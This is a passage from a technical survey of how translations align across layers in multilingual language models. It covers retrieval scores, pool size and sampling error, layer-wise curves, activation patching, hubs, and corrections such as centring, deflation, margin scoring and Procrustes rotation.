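Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured the effect of pool size on a related score. They took images with captions and checked how much an image's ten nearest images overlapped with its caption's ten nearest captions. The overlap was 13.5% in a pool of 1,024 pairs and 0.8% in a pool of 15 million. When they instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the pool, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that two items in a small pool can be neighbours simply because nothing closer is available. For translation retrieval, this suggests that R@1 among 100 sentences is a rather coarse test, closer to R@10 among 1,000 than to R@1 among 1,000.

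A pool's difficulty depends on how similar its candidates are, as well as on its size. One score that Al Ali and colleagues tested uses only four candidates, but they share a passage and differ only in the answer that follows it.

Pool size can also distort comparisons within a single benchmark. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *Dual-Alignment Pre-training for Cross-lingual Sentence Embedding* that some Tatoeba languages have 1,000 sentence pairs and others only about 200. Accuracy was much lower for the languages with few pairs. Because a smaller pool should make retrieval easier, the scores probably understate how far behind these languages are. Their accuracy also differed by more than 30% between the two retrieval directions, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that small test sets are unreliable.

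### Sampling error

Random variation probably doesn't explain a gap that large. If a study tests $n$ queries and the score is $s$, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With 200 queries and a score near 0.5, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for each direction and about 5 points for the difference between them. A gap of 30 points would be six times the latter. Hubs are a more likely cause than sampling error because they can greatly lower the score in one direction without affecting the other, as Swahili 4 does on a small scale in the example.

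For the usual FLORES samples, the formula gives these 95% margins of error:

| Score | 100 queries | 997 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.10 | ±0.03 |
| 0.9 | ±0.06 | ±0.02 |

These margins are probably somewhat too narrow, because the queries share one pool and a single hub can make many of them fail together. With 100 sentences, the difference between two languages that score 0.55 and 0.62 may be due to chance.

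Comparisons between layers can be more precise, because every layer processes the same sentences. They depend on how many queries change from failure to success and how many change from success to failure. Suppose R@1 rises from 0.60 to 0.65 between two layers on 100 queries. If five queries improve and none get worse, the rise is fairly convincing, since all five changes would go the same way by chance only 6% of the time. If 20 improve and 15 get worse, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Published layer curves usually show only the totals, which don't distinguish these two cases.

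### From many layers to one number

A 32-layer model has 32 scores for each pair of languages. To compare models or languages, researchers usually reduce these to one number, in different ways. Kargaran and colleagues report the mean and the maximum over all layers. Al Ali and colleagues take the maximum. Liu and Niehues average the even-numbered layers, and Rooryck and colleagues average layers 6 to 11 of their 12-layer models.

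The choice can change which model comes first. These are Kargaran and colleagues' mutual scores on FLORES, averaged over 116 languages:

| Model | Mean over layers | Maximum over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Gemma 2 has the highest mean score across layers, and the larger Llama has the highest maximum. The maximum measures how well translations match at the model's best layer. The mean also depends on what share of the layers match well, so it is lower for a model that aligns languages very well but only in a narrow band of layers. It also includes the last layers, where a decoder has to keep languages apart.

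A third option is to fix a depth in advance. Godoy Ortiz used the halfway point in four models, with 40 candidates per query. With the dominant directions removed, R@1 at that depth was 0.73 for Qwen 2.5, 0.61 for Llama 3.2, 0.40 for Pythia and 0.33 for Gemma 4. But Gemma reached 0.70 at 35% of its depth, so its last place at the halfway point reflects the location of its peak more than its ability to match translations.

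The maximum doesn't have this problem, but it is biased upwards, because chance is likely to have raised the best layer's score on the sentences tested. Suppose all 32 layers have a true R@1 of 0.60 and their errors are independent. The highest of the 32 scores would then average about 0.70 with 100 queries and about 0.63 with 997. The real bias is smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and tend to make the same errors, and it is smaller still if one layer is clearly better than the others. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025), which matches sentences by the activity of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, gives higher retrieval accuracy as its reason for taking a maximum.

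The bias also grows with the number of layers, which gives deeper models an advantage. Gröger and colleagues showed this by simulating pairs of models with random data. As they increased the depth from 2 to 128 layers, the highest similarity between any two layers rose, although the models had nothing in common. To correct for this, they apply the same shuffle to every layer, take the maximum similarity, and repeat this many times to see how high a maximum chance can produce. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure.

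This remedy shows whether a maximum is above chance, but it does little to correct a high one. In the example with 32 layers and 100 queries, shuffling would rarely give a maximum above 0.05. Gröger and colleagues' correction subtracts this threshold and rescales the result so that a perfect score stays at 1. It turns 0.70 into 0.68, though the true value is 0.60. A more direct solution is to choose the layer on one set of sentences and report its score on another. FLORES has two public sets that can be used for this, one of 997 sentences and one of 1,012.

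## How the score changes from layer to layer

Plotting the score at every layer shows where in a model translations match best, and it avoids having to choose one layer. Liu and Niehues plotted this curve for the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, testing all 1,190 directions between 35 languages. In each direction, they averaged each sentence's hidden states and used margin scoring to search for its translation among 997 FLORES sentences. In both models, accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

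Even so, the average over all directions stayed below 50%, and Llama scored higher than Qwen. Low-resource languages, for which little training text exists, scored less than half the overall average. In many of them, Qwen's accuracy was 0%.

These numbers look worse than MEXA's partly because the test is harder. The candidate pool is ten times larger, and at most 68 of the 1,190 directions have English on one side. In the rest, neither language is English, and a match can fail because the model represents either one poorly.

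Averaging over so many translation directions also hides differences between languages. A language that scores near zero at every layer has no meaningful peak and only lowers the average curve. The finding that scores peak in the middle layers therefore applies mostly to languages that these models handle fairly well.

### Effects of language, script and model size

Kargaran and colleagues plotted curves for 20 combinations of language and script, each paired with English, over the 32 layers of Llama 1 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores were low in the first layers and rose towards the middle. Languages common on the web scored higher across the layers than rarer ones. Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 1 most clearly in high-resource languages, and the rarer languages still had a lot of room for improvement.

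They also projected Llama 3.1's sentence vectors onto two dimensions at three points in the network. The sentences cluster by language at the input and at layer 32. At layer 13 they mix, except for those in the very low-resource languages with the lowest scores, which stay in separate clusters. Such projections can distort distances, so they illustrate the curves but add little independent evidence.

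The scores may be low partly because the hidden states of low-resource languages are more crowded together. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) measured the average cosine between random tokens from FLORES sentences in 30 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cosine was higher for languages with less text in a large web collection, with a rank correlation of −0.93 both a quarter of the way and halfway through the network. All the languages except Amharic use the Latin script, so differences in script can't explain this. If unrelated tokens have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, sentence vectors may also be harder to tell apart, and more distractors would be close to the translation.

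However, Meyer and Buys did not test retrieval. A direction that all candidates share raises every cosine without necessarily changing the ranking. The pattern also varies between model families. In Gemma 3 4B, languages with more text tended to be more crowded a quarter of the way through the model (a correlation of +0.80) but less crowded at the halfway point (−0.75).

The effect of script is hard to separate from the effect of familiarity. When Kargaran and colleagues compared Arabic in its own script with Arabic in Latin letters, both Llama models matched sentences to their translations better in the Arabic script, even though Llama 1's tokenizer splits that script into little more than single characters. The models were probably trained on far more Arabic in its usual script, which would outweigh the poor splitting. Among very low-resource languages, though, those in the Latin script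 tended to score higher. Kargaran and colleagues think this is because the tokenizer suits Latin letters better.

Larger models have higher best scores. On FLORES, Llama 3.1 70B had a clearly higher average best score than the 8B version, but almost the same mean over layers. This may be because good matches fill a smaller share of the larger model's 80 layers than of the smaller model's 32. The Bible results support this explanation only weakly, because the mean was about half the best score in both models. The best score rose from 0.42 in the 8B model to 0.66 in the 70B model, and the mean rose from 0.21 to 0.32.

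Newer models don't always score higher. On FLORES, Llama 2 7B had a lower average best score (0.25) than Llama 1 7B (0.36). But Llama 2 scored higher on the Bible verses (0.27 against 0.24) and on all three multiple-choice tests outside English. Llama 3 8B improved much more, reaching 0.65 on FLORES. It had much more training text and a new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, so we can't tell from the scores which mattered more.

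### Explaining the rise, the plateau and the fall

The score typically rises through the early layers, stays high for a while and falls towards the end. Researchers usually explain the rise as the model assembling meaning from tokens, the plateau as processing that languages share, and the fall as the model preparing to write in a particular language. Each explanation needs separate evidence, because the score measures only how often translations are nearest to each other at each layer.

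The score rises over the first several layers as the model combines word pieces and uses context. At the input, a token has the same vector in every sentence, so the English word "closes" starts with the same vector whether a museum closes or a speaker closes with a joke. In the Swahili sentence, the verb *hufungwa* ("is usually closed") may be split into three tokens, none of which means "closed" on its own. In the earliest layers, translations can therefore match mainly through tokens they share, such as names and numbers.

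If this explanation is right, splitting words into more pieces should delay the rise. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) tested the effect of tokenizers by training bilingual models from scratch. Each model had a billion parameters and 16 layers, and was trained on English and one of German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They gave every tokenizer a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, but built the tokenizers from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. When 419 languages share the vocabulary, each gets few whole words, so its text breaks into more tokens.

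For English and German, the mutual match score first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with the 20-, five- and two-language tokenizers. The better tokenizers had an advantage mostly in layers 0 to 8, because the later layers scored high with all of the tokenizers.

This is good evidence that tokenization affects the rise, since the researchers changed only the tokenizer. However, they trained only one model for each combination of tokenizer and language pair, so a shift of a single layer could be chance. The trend also had exceptions. French scores in the early and middle layers hardly changed between the 20- and five-language tokenizers, and Chinese scores fell between the five- and two-language ones. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that extra vocabulary helps Chinese less because a fairly small set of characters already covers most written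 Chinese.

High scores in the middle layers don't prove that a model processes two languages together. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) matches sentences between separate models that each learned a single language. The models' vectors have no common coordinates, so the method first uses known translations to calculate the rotation that best maps one model's vectors onto the other's. Retrieval accuracy then peaked at layers 6 to 8 of 12 across 36 language pairs, reaching 98% for English–French and 92% for English–Arabic.

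These models could not have shared any processing, yet their curve also peaks in the middle layers, so a middle peak alone is weak evidence of shared processing. One likely reason for the peak is that the middle layers of any language model represent meaning best, whatever languages it was trained on. The accuracies for these models are probably inflated, because the candidate pool included the sentences used to calculate the rotation. Retrieval within one multilingual model is also a harder test, since it normally compares the vectors without a rotation.

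Activation patching, a more direct test, copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used it on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They chose sentences that the model translated well from one language, such as Hindi, but badly from another, such as Kashmiri. They copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a successful run on a different sentence.

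Up to layer 16, copying the state from the right sentence produced almost no better translations than copying it from a wrong one. At layer 17, halfway through the network, translations using the right sentence scored 4.4 points higher on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. The advantage lasted into the late layers. A hidden state computed from Hindi could therefore supply content that the model had failed to get from Kashmiri.

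The same layer stood out on Belebele's reading questions. Copying the state from a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from other questions gave about 26%, close to guessing among four options. The question results are less informative about shared meaning, because a state taken just after "Answer:" may already contain the letter of the chosen option. The translation results don't have this problem, but they improved only slightly.

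The score falls at the end of a decoder because next-token prediction keeps languages apart there. This happens at every position in the sentence, so averaging over tokens doesn't remove the effect.

Wu and colleagues used templates to change the language of the expected next word while keeping the sentences and the layer the same. At the last layer of Llama 2 7B, translations matched far more often with an English template for every sentence than with templates in each sentence's own language. The shared wording of the English template may account for part of the increase, but the low score at the last layer still seems to depend heavily on what the model is about to write.

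Other experiments also place the choice of output language late. In Gemma 3 4B, Qian and Scherrer found that the model settled on a specific language other than English at around layer 24, about 70% of the way through. They found the same order in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, at different layers. But patching could already switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16, just before content began to transfer, so the order isn't simply content first and language second. And when the languages were closely related, changing the final hidden state in later layers did not change the model's choice.

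*Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) tracks the layer at which a summary in the target language becomes detectable in the hidden states. For most languages, the signal rose sharply at layer 29 in Qwen3.5 9B and at layer 35 in Tiny Aya Global, a small model trained more evenly across languages. In both models, the signal began to appear several layers before that rise. In the Qwen models, Chinese appeared at much earlier layers than the other languages.

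The last layer can also control the output language almost by itself. In *LinguaMap* (2026), a model gave only 9% of its answers in the right language, averaged over Spanish, French, Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. One round of fine-tuning on the last layer alone raised this to nearly 100%. Average task accuracy, with English included, hardly changed, although accuracy in Hindi fell from 49% to 23%. This result shows what the last layer can learn to do, but an untuned model may still determine the output language in an earlier layer.

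### Where the peak lies

The peak is often near the middle, but its position varies between models.

| Model | Layers | Where translations match best |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 12 | Layers 7–8 |
| Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | 32 and 28 | Middle layers |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | Well before the halfway point |
| Bilingual models with 1B parameters | 16 | Late layers, with a drop at the last |
| Pairs of single-language models | 12 | Layers 6–8 |

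Von Rad and colleagues' bilingual models differ most from the usual pattern. Their scores kept rising into the later layers and fell only at the end. These models are small and were trained on only two languages and 30 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards. Any of these differences might explain the late peak. The measure is probably not the cause, because von Rad and colleagues used the same mutual match score and position-weighted mean as Kargaran and colleagues.

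Godoy Ortiz reports an R@1 of 0.70 for Gemma 4 at 35% of the model's depth, well above its score at the halfway point. The true peak may be higher and at a different depth. Arabic, the weakest language at the halfway point, had an R@1 of 0.82 at its own best layer. If Arabic is also among the weaker languages at that layer, the average across languages there must be well above 0.70.

The language has little effect on which layer scores highest. In each of Godoy Ortiz's four models, the scores for English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese all peaked at the same depth, although the peak scores differed considerably. Between single-language models, the best layer was 8 for English paired with French, Chinese or Arabic, and 6 for English paired with Russian, so it was only weakly related to how different the languages are. In mBERT, the best layer was 7 or 8 for all four languages in XTREME.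 A researcher could therefore choose a layer using languages with plenty of parallel text and use the same layer for languages with little, although these studies include few low-resource languages.

The choice of tokens may matter more. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) compares English with other languages in the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B while the model answers questions about a passage. Similarity to English was highest about a third of the way through the network for the question's tokens. For the passage's tokens, it had a small peak at about 40% and a higher one at about 70%. For the last token of the prompt, it levelled off from the halfway point. These are raw similarities with no distractors, so a retrieval curve could look different. But they suggest that last-token and mean-pooled curves from the same model may peak at different layers, and that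 a curve for isolated sentences may not show where translations are closest during a task.

Correcting the vectors can change the curve's shape as well as its height. Pires and colleagues shifted the vectors and found a much less distinct peak for mBERT than XTREME did without shifting them, though the two tests used different sentences. In the models Godoy Ortiz tested, removing the dominant directions improved retrieval for every language at every depth tested. A low score on uncorrected vectors may therefore mean that translations do match at that layer but something else in the vectors obscures the match. These results don't establish whether correction also moves the peak.

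### How the curve develops during training

Von Rad and colleagues also calculated the curve at successive checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Scores generally rose throughout the 30 billion tokens of training, especially for Arabic and Chinese, which don't share a script with English. The five-language tokenizer's advantage over the 419-language one in the early and middle layers appeared after 2 to 5 billion tokens and lasted until training ended.

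The middle layers may start to align very early in training. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) follows models trained with different amounts of translated text. After 5,000 training steps, all of them already had a bump in similarity between languages in the middle layers, and its size had no clear relation to the amount of translated text. The measure was a form of canonical correlation, which finds the combinations of two sets of numbers that vary together most closely. It doesn't require a sentence to be nearest to its translation, so retrieval scores could start to rise later.

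Early checkpoints are often missing for larger models. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses activation patching to test whether models share the meanings of words between languages. In Apertus 8B, an open model trained on 1,811 languages, patching already worked at the first public checkpoint and did not improve much afterwards. That checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens, seven times as many as von Rad and colleagues' models saw in total. Patching did improve during training in OLMo 2 7B, which learned from far less multilingual text and has a public checkpoint after 1 billion tokens. Most of the change in Apertus may have come before its first public checkpoint.

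Ordinary fine-tuning has little effect on a finished model's curve. Liu and Niehues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 to pick out details such as dates and places from users' requests, in either English alone or five languages. Neither kind of training made much difference to how well translations matched. After the five-language training, average accuracy over 20 languages and the even-numbered layers went from 39.1% to 39.4% in Llama and from 21.4% to 20.9% in Qwen. Training a model directly to place translations close together can change the curve a great deal.

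### Newer models and closed models

Few retrieval curves exist for the most recent open models. Al Ali and colleagues computed scores at every layer of Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B, but their analysis uses only each language's best layer.

Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Researchers have mostly compared languages in these models by averaging the router's weights over all the tokens of a sentence and measuring how similar that average is to the one for the sentence's translation.

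*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that routing differs between languages in the early and late layers and is most similar in the middle ones. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for English, Chinese and Arabic. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses layer-by-layer curves of routing similarity to choose the middle layers for training in four models, including Qwen3 30B-A3B and GPT-OSS 20B.

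The routing curves resemble the retrieval curves, but they are a weaker test because they compare each sentence only with its translation. If the middle layers sent most text of a similar kind to the same experts, unrelated sentences would have similar routing there too, not just translations. A retrieval test would detect this because it also compares each sentence with sentences that are not its translation. Two sentences can also use the same experts but have different hidden states, so Bandarkar and colleagues also measured the similarity of hidden states in Qwen3 30B-A3B. Again, they did not check whether the translation was the nearest candidate.

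All of these measurements require access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers can run them only on models with open weights. Kargaran and colleagues point out that developers of closed models could run the test themselves and publish the scores. Al Ali and colleagues suggest a rougher substitute that needs only the tokenizer. It measures how easily a word-alignment program can pair the tokens of translated sentences. In most of their comparisons, it was a considerably worse predictor of performance than scores from hidden states. It also gives one number per language pair, so it can't show how alignment changes from layer to layer.

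## Language offsets, shared directions and hubs

Raw retrieval scores can be low even when representations are aligned across languages, because sentence vectors also contain parts that have little to do with meaning. These parts can cause a wrong candidate to rank above the translation. Correcting for them can more than double R@1 on the same hidden states.

### The parts of a sentence vector

With parallel sentences, we can split each sentence vector $v$ at a layer into four parts:

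$$v = c + o_L + m + r$$

The common mean $c$ is the average over all sentences in all languages. The language offset $o_L$ is the average for language $L$ minus $c$. The meaning part $m$ is the average, over a sentence and all its translations, of what remains after subtracting $c$ and each language's offset. The remainder $r$ is everything else, such as the effects of wording and length. This split is possible for any model, so only the sizes and directions of the parts are informative.

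Take an English query $i$ and a Swahili candidate $j$, and leave out the remainders for now. Let $d$ be the Swahili offset minus the English one, which is in effect added to every candidate. The squared Euclidean distance (ordinary straight-line distance) between the two vectors is

$$\|m_i - m_j\|^2 + \|d\|^2 - 2\,m_i \cdot d + 2\,m_j \cdot d$$

The second and third terms are the same for every candidate, so the offset can change the ranking only through the last term, $m_j \cdot d$. If $d$ is at right angles to all the meaning parts, this term is zero and the offset does not affect the ranking, however large it is. Otherwise, some candidates move closer to every query and others move farther away.

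Suppose the meaning part is a single number, 1 for the museum sentence and 0 for the copper sentence. If $d$ has length 5 and is at right angles to this axis, the English museum sentence is 5.00 from its Swahili translation and 5.10 from the Swahili copper sentence, so the translation is still closer. If $d$ has a length of only 0.8 but points in the positive direction along the axis, the translation moves to 1.8 and the Swahili copper sentence to 0.8. Their distances from the English museum sentence are then 0.8 and 0.2, so retrieval picks the copper sentence.

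Cosine similarity differs from Euclidean distance in two ways. The common mean cancels out of a Euclidean distance but not out of a cosine. Cosine also divides by each candidate's length, so even an offset at right angles to meaning can change the ranking. Suppose $c + o_L$ has length 10 in both languages, with a cosine of 0.8 between the two, and the query's meaning part has length 5 and is at right angles to both. The query then has a cosine of 0.840 with its translation, but 0.844 with a distractor whose meaning part points in the same direction and is a quarter longer. Euclidean distance would rank the translation first. This particular problem disappears if all the meaning parts have the same length.

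### How hubs arise

A simple way to find hubs is to count how many queries have a given candidate among their $k$ nearest neighbors. *Cross-language Sentence Selection via Data Augmentation and Rationale Training* (2021) treats a high count as a sign of a hub. With 100 queries and 100 candidates, the average count for $k = 1$ is 1. If one candidate is nearest to 25 queries, at least 24 of those queries retrieve the wrong translation.

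Anisotropy can produce hubs. Suppose every vector is the sum of the same shared part, of length 10, and a remaining part at right angles to it. If the remaining parts of a query and its translation each have length 3 and a cosine of 0.33 with each other, the full vectors have a cosine of 0.945. An unrelated candidate whose remaining part has length 1 and is at right angles to the query's lies closer to the shared direction. Its cosine with the query is 0.953, so it ranks above the translation, as it would for any other query in the same position. Without the shared part, the translation's cosine with the query is 0.33 and the hub's is 0. Long sentences can become hubs in this way.

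Sometimes most of the shared part is in a single outlier dimension, a position in the vector whose values are far larger than the rest. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) reports an example in the encoder XLM-R. At layer 8, the average cosine between random sentences is 0.92, and dimension 588 accounts for most of it. Setting that dimension to zero raised accuracy on Tatoeba from 50.4% to 53.0%. Removing 18 large dimensions raised accuracy to 60.1% and lowered the average cosine to 0.47. A version of the model trained to produce sentence vectors scored 85.2% without removing any dimensions, so outliers explained only part of the gap between the two models.

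As with Tatoeba, a large gap between the two search directions can be a sign of hubs. When Wu and colleagues searched between English and Spanish using templates in each sentence's own language, the translation was among the five nearest candidates 76% of the time in one direction and 12% in the other.

Researchers disagree about how much anisotropy contributes to these failures. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured anisotropy in 21 decoder models. At the layers where languages mixed most, random hidden states had average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99. They measured this mixing with an index from 0 to 1, based on how often a token's nearest neighbours belonged to other languages. Subtracting the common mean changed the index by only 0.003 on average. A common mean can therefore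 make every cosine high with little effect on which languages are close together. However, the index doesn't check whether the neighbours are translations, so retrieval could change more than the index does.

*Hubness, Not Anisotropy, Drives Cross-Lingual Retrieval Asymmetry in Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) matched 6,518 idioms and proverbs in English, Bangla, Hindi and Arabic, and examined how often a match worked in both directions. Hubs explained 30% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, while anisotropy explained 0.3%. Adjusting the scores for hubs closed 63.5% of the gap between the worst and best cases. Deleting the hub vectors had a far smaller effect, perhaps because other candidates near the centre took their place.

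This is limited evidence about decoder hidden states. The study tested five embedding models, which developers train to produce vectors for comparing texts, and this training can greatly reduce anisotropy. The version of XLM-R trained for sentence vectors had an average cosine of 0.35 at layer 8, compared with 0.92 for the original. The outcome is also closely tied to hubs by definition, since a hub can be the mutual match of only one query, so some of the 30% follows from arithmetic. The result also does not rule out anisotropy as a cause of the hubs.

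### Centring

The simplest correction is to subtract an average from every vector. Subtracting each language's own average removes $c$, $o_L$ and the term $m_j \cdot d$. The shift that Pires and colleagues applied to mBERT has the same effect on Euclidean distances.

Centring requires sentences in each language but no knowledge of which ones match. The sentences should cover the same subjects, though. If the English average comes from news and the Swahili one from Bible verses, the averages also differ because of subject, and subtracting them can push translations apart. Parallel sentences avoid this problem because their average meaning is the same in every language. Centring also can't correct differences between languages beyond a constant offset, such as the same distinction in meaning lying along different directions.

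Subtracting one average from all languages is a weaker correction. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, compared two versions of it in 38 trained embedding models. One subtracts the estimated mean $\mu$. The other removes each vector's whole component along the direction of $\mu$:

$$e' = e - (e \cdot \hat{\mu})\,\hat{\mu}, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|}$$

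They predicted that the second version would work better because an error in the estimated length of $\mu$ no longer matters, and their results agreed. On a task of matching translated news sentences, this version significantly improved 82% of the models and worsened 11% of them.

Ren and colleagues estimated the mean from 100,000 sentences of English Wikipedia, so it contains the English offset as well as the common mean. Subtracting it from Swahili vectors leaves the difference between the Swahili and English offsets in place. Even a clear improvement from this method is therefore weak evidence of how much harm language offsets do.

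### Deflation

Deflation removes the directions along which the vectors vary most. The researcher first subtracts the average of all the sentences at a layer, then finds the direction with the greatest variance, then the direction at right angles to it with the next greatest, and so on. If $\tilde{x}$ is a centred vector and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the first $k$ directions, each of length 1, the deflated vector is

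$$x^{(-k)} = \tilde{x} - \sum_{a=1}^{k} (\tilde{x} \cdot p_a)\,p_a$$

When sentences from several languages are pooled, large language offsets account for much of the variance, so deflation removes them without language labels. It also removes any meaning that varies along the same directions, while centring each language separately keeps that meaning.

Godoy Ortiz compared R@1 before and after deflation halfway through each model. The Arabic and Chinese columns each average the results with that language as source and as target.

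| Model | All five languages | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.346 → 0.726 | 0.24 → 0.59 | 0.31 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.225 → 0.608 | 0.10 → 0.44 | 0.12 → 0.61 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.175 → 0.401 | 0.06 → 0.18 | 0.16 → 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.220 → 0.330 | 0.13 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.27 |

At this layer, Llama's Chinese translations rarely match before deflation, but afterward they match about as often as the German ones do (0.60). Deflation doesn't use any information about which sentences are translations and only removes information from the vectors, so what remains must already have contained what was needed to find the matches. This is good evidence of hidden alignment, although a pool of 40 candidates is an easy test. Gemma's deflated score is still low, partly because the halfway point is well past its peak.

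The number of directions to remove is a matter of judgement, and a study that tries only one number could easily miss how much the choice affects the result. Godoy Ortiz mainly removed five from mean-pooled vectors, or eight in Pythia, but also tried every number from one to ten. With one, two or three removed, the expected order of closeness (same property, related property, unrelated) held at no layer of any model. With four removed, it held at some layers in every model. In Gemma, it held at 12 layers with four removed, 6 layers with six removed and 17 layers with ten removed.

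It is also unclear what the removed directions encode. Godoy Ortiz thinks they mostly encode things like language identity. But Holmström and colleagues found that in several models that mix languages strongly, including Qwen3 8B, two directions held 98% of the variance at the layer where mixing peaked, and these two didn't reveal the language at all.

Both findings could be right if the first one or two directions reflect outlier dimensions and the next few reflect language. The offsets of five languages, measured from their common mean, span at most four dimensions, so removing one or two directions would leave some of them in place. That would fit the finding that removing up to three directions brought no improvement. But the two studies used different models and languages, so this is only a possible explanation.

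Mahalanobis distance shrinks the dominant directions instead of deleting them. It divides the difference between two vectors along each direction by how much the vectors vary along it. With this distance and mean pooling, Godoy Ortiz found that close translations were, on average, the nearest kind of pair in all four models, even without deflation. But with the same distance, differently worded sentences about the same property, such as "It has a very high temperature" and "You would burn yourself on it", were generally farther apart than sentences about different properties.

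### Margin scoring

Margin scoring leaves the vectors alone and adjusts the similarity scores. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, divide the cosine between a query $x$ and a candidate $y$ by the average cosine between each of them and its nearest neighbours in the other language:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{\cos(x,y)}{\displaystyle\sum_{z \in N_k(x)} \frac{\cos(x,z)}{2k} + \sum_{z \in N_k(y)} \frac{\cos(y,z)}{2k}}$$

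Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ sentences in the other language that are nearest to $x$, and $N_k(y)$ is defined the same way for $y$. The value of $k$ is normally 4. A hub has high cosines with its neighbours, so its scores are divided by a larger number.

Suppose an English query has a cosine of 0.80 with its Swahili translation and 0.82 with a hub. The query's average cosine with its four nearest Swahili sentences is 0.76. The translation's average cosine with its four nearest English sentences is 0.70, and the hub's is 0.80.

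| Candidate | Cosine with query | Average of the two neighbourhoods | Margin score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.80 | (0.76 + 0.70)/2 = 0.73 | 1.10 |
| Hub | 0.82 | (0.76 + 0.80)/2 = 0.78 | 1.05 |

The hub scores higher than the translation on cosine but lower on margin. The query's average is the same for both candidates, so only the candidates' averages can change their order.

Subtracting the neighbourhood average instead of dividing by it gives 0.07 for the translation and 0.04 for the hub. This difference is proportional to cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (2019) describes as a penalty on the similarity scores of hubs.

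Artetxe and Schwenk tested these scores on BUCC with an encoder they had trained on translations. When they took the best match for each source sentence, F1 for English and German was 77.0 with cosine, 94.4 with subtraction and 94.8 with division. Only about 2–3% of the sentences in BUCC have a translation in the collection, so the method also needs a cutoff for rejecting false pairs. One French sentence had four English neighbours with cosines between 0.808 and 0.818, none of them a translation. Another had a correct translation at 0.737, and its next candidate was at 0.499. A cosine cutoff low enough to accept the correct translation would also accept the four false ones, but a cutoff on a margin score can separate them. Retrieval tests would probably gain less from margin scores, because they always have a correct answer and need no cutoff, so only the improvement in ranking would carry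 over.

Margin scoring also penalises a sentence with many close paraphrases in the pool, because they raise its average similarity to its nearest neighbours, as happens with a hub. Artetxe and Schwenk expect this to be rare in large collections, but it could matter more in a small pool built around a few topics.

The average that Liu and Niehues found across 35 languages was below 50% even with margin scoring, which corrects for hubs. Hubs are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low average, although margin scoring may not remove their whole effect.

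### Fitted rotations

Centring can't correct for languages that have similar arrangements of sentences in different orientations. A fitted rotation can. The usual method, Procrustes analysis, starts with known translations. If the columns of $A$ are the vectors of the sentences in one language and the columns of $B$ are those of their translations, it looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\|WA - B\|_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^\top W = I$$

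The best $W$ minimises the square root of the summed squared distances between paired vectors. $W$ can rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them, so distances within a language stay the same. To find $W$, the researcher computes the singular value decomposition $BA^\top = U \Sigma V^\top$ and sets $W = UV^\top$. The researcher then multiplies new vectors by $W$ and searches as before.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three requirements for rotation: equal numbers of dimensions on both sides, a linear relationship, and known or estimated translation pairs. Within one model, the dimensions always match. Unlike the other corrections, rotation requires the researcher to use translations to determine where translations should lie.

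A good test therefore uses different sentences for fitting and scoring. Wu and colleagues fitted their rotations on 1,997 news sentences and tested them on FLORES, which comes mostly from Wikipedia, so the rise in average R@5 from 25% to 71% can't come from fitting the rotations to the test pairs. But with the English template, which already brought the languages close together, rotation lowered R@5 from 84% to 74% in one direction between Japanese and Arabic.

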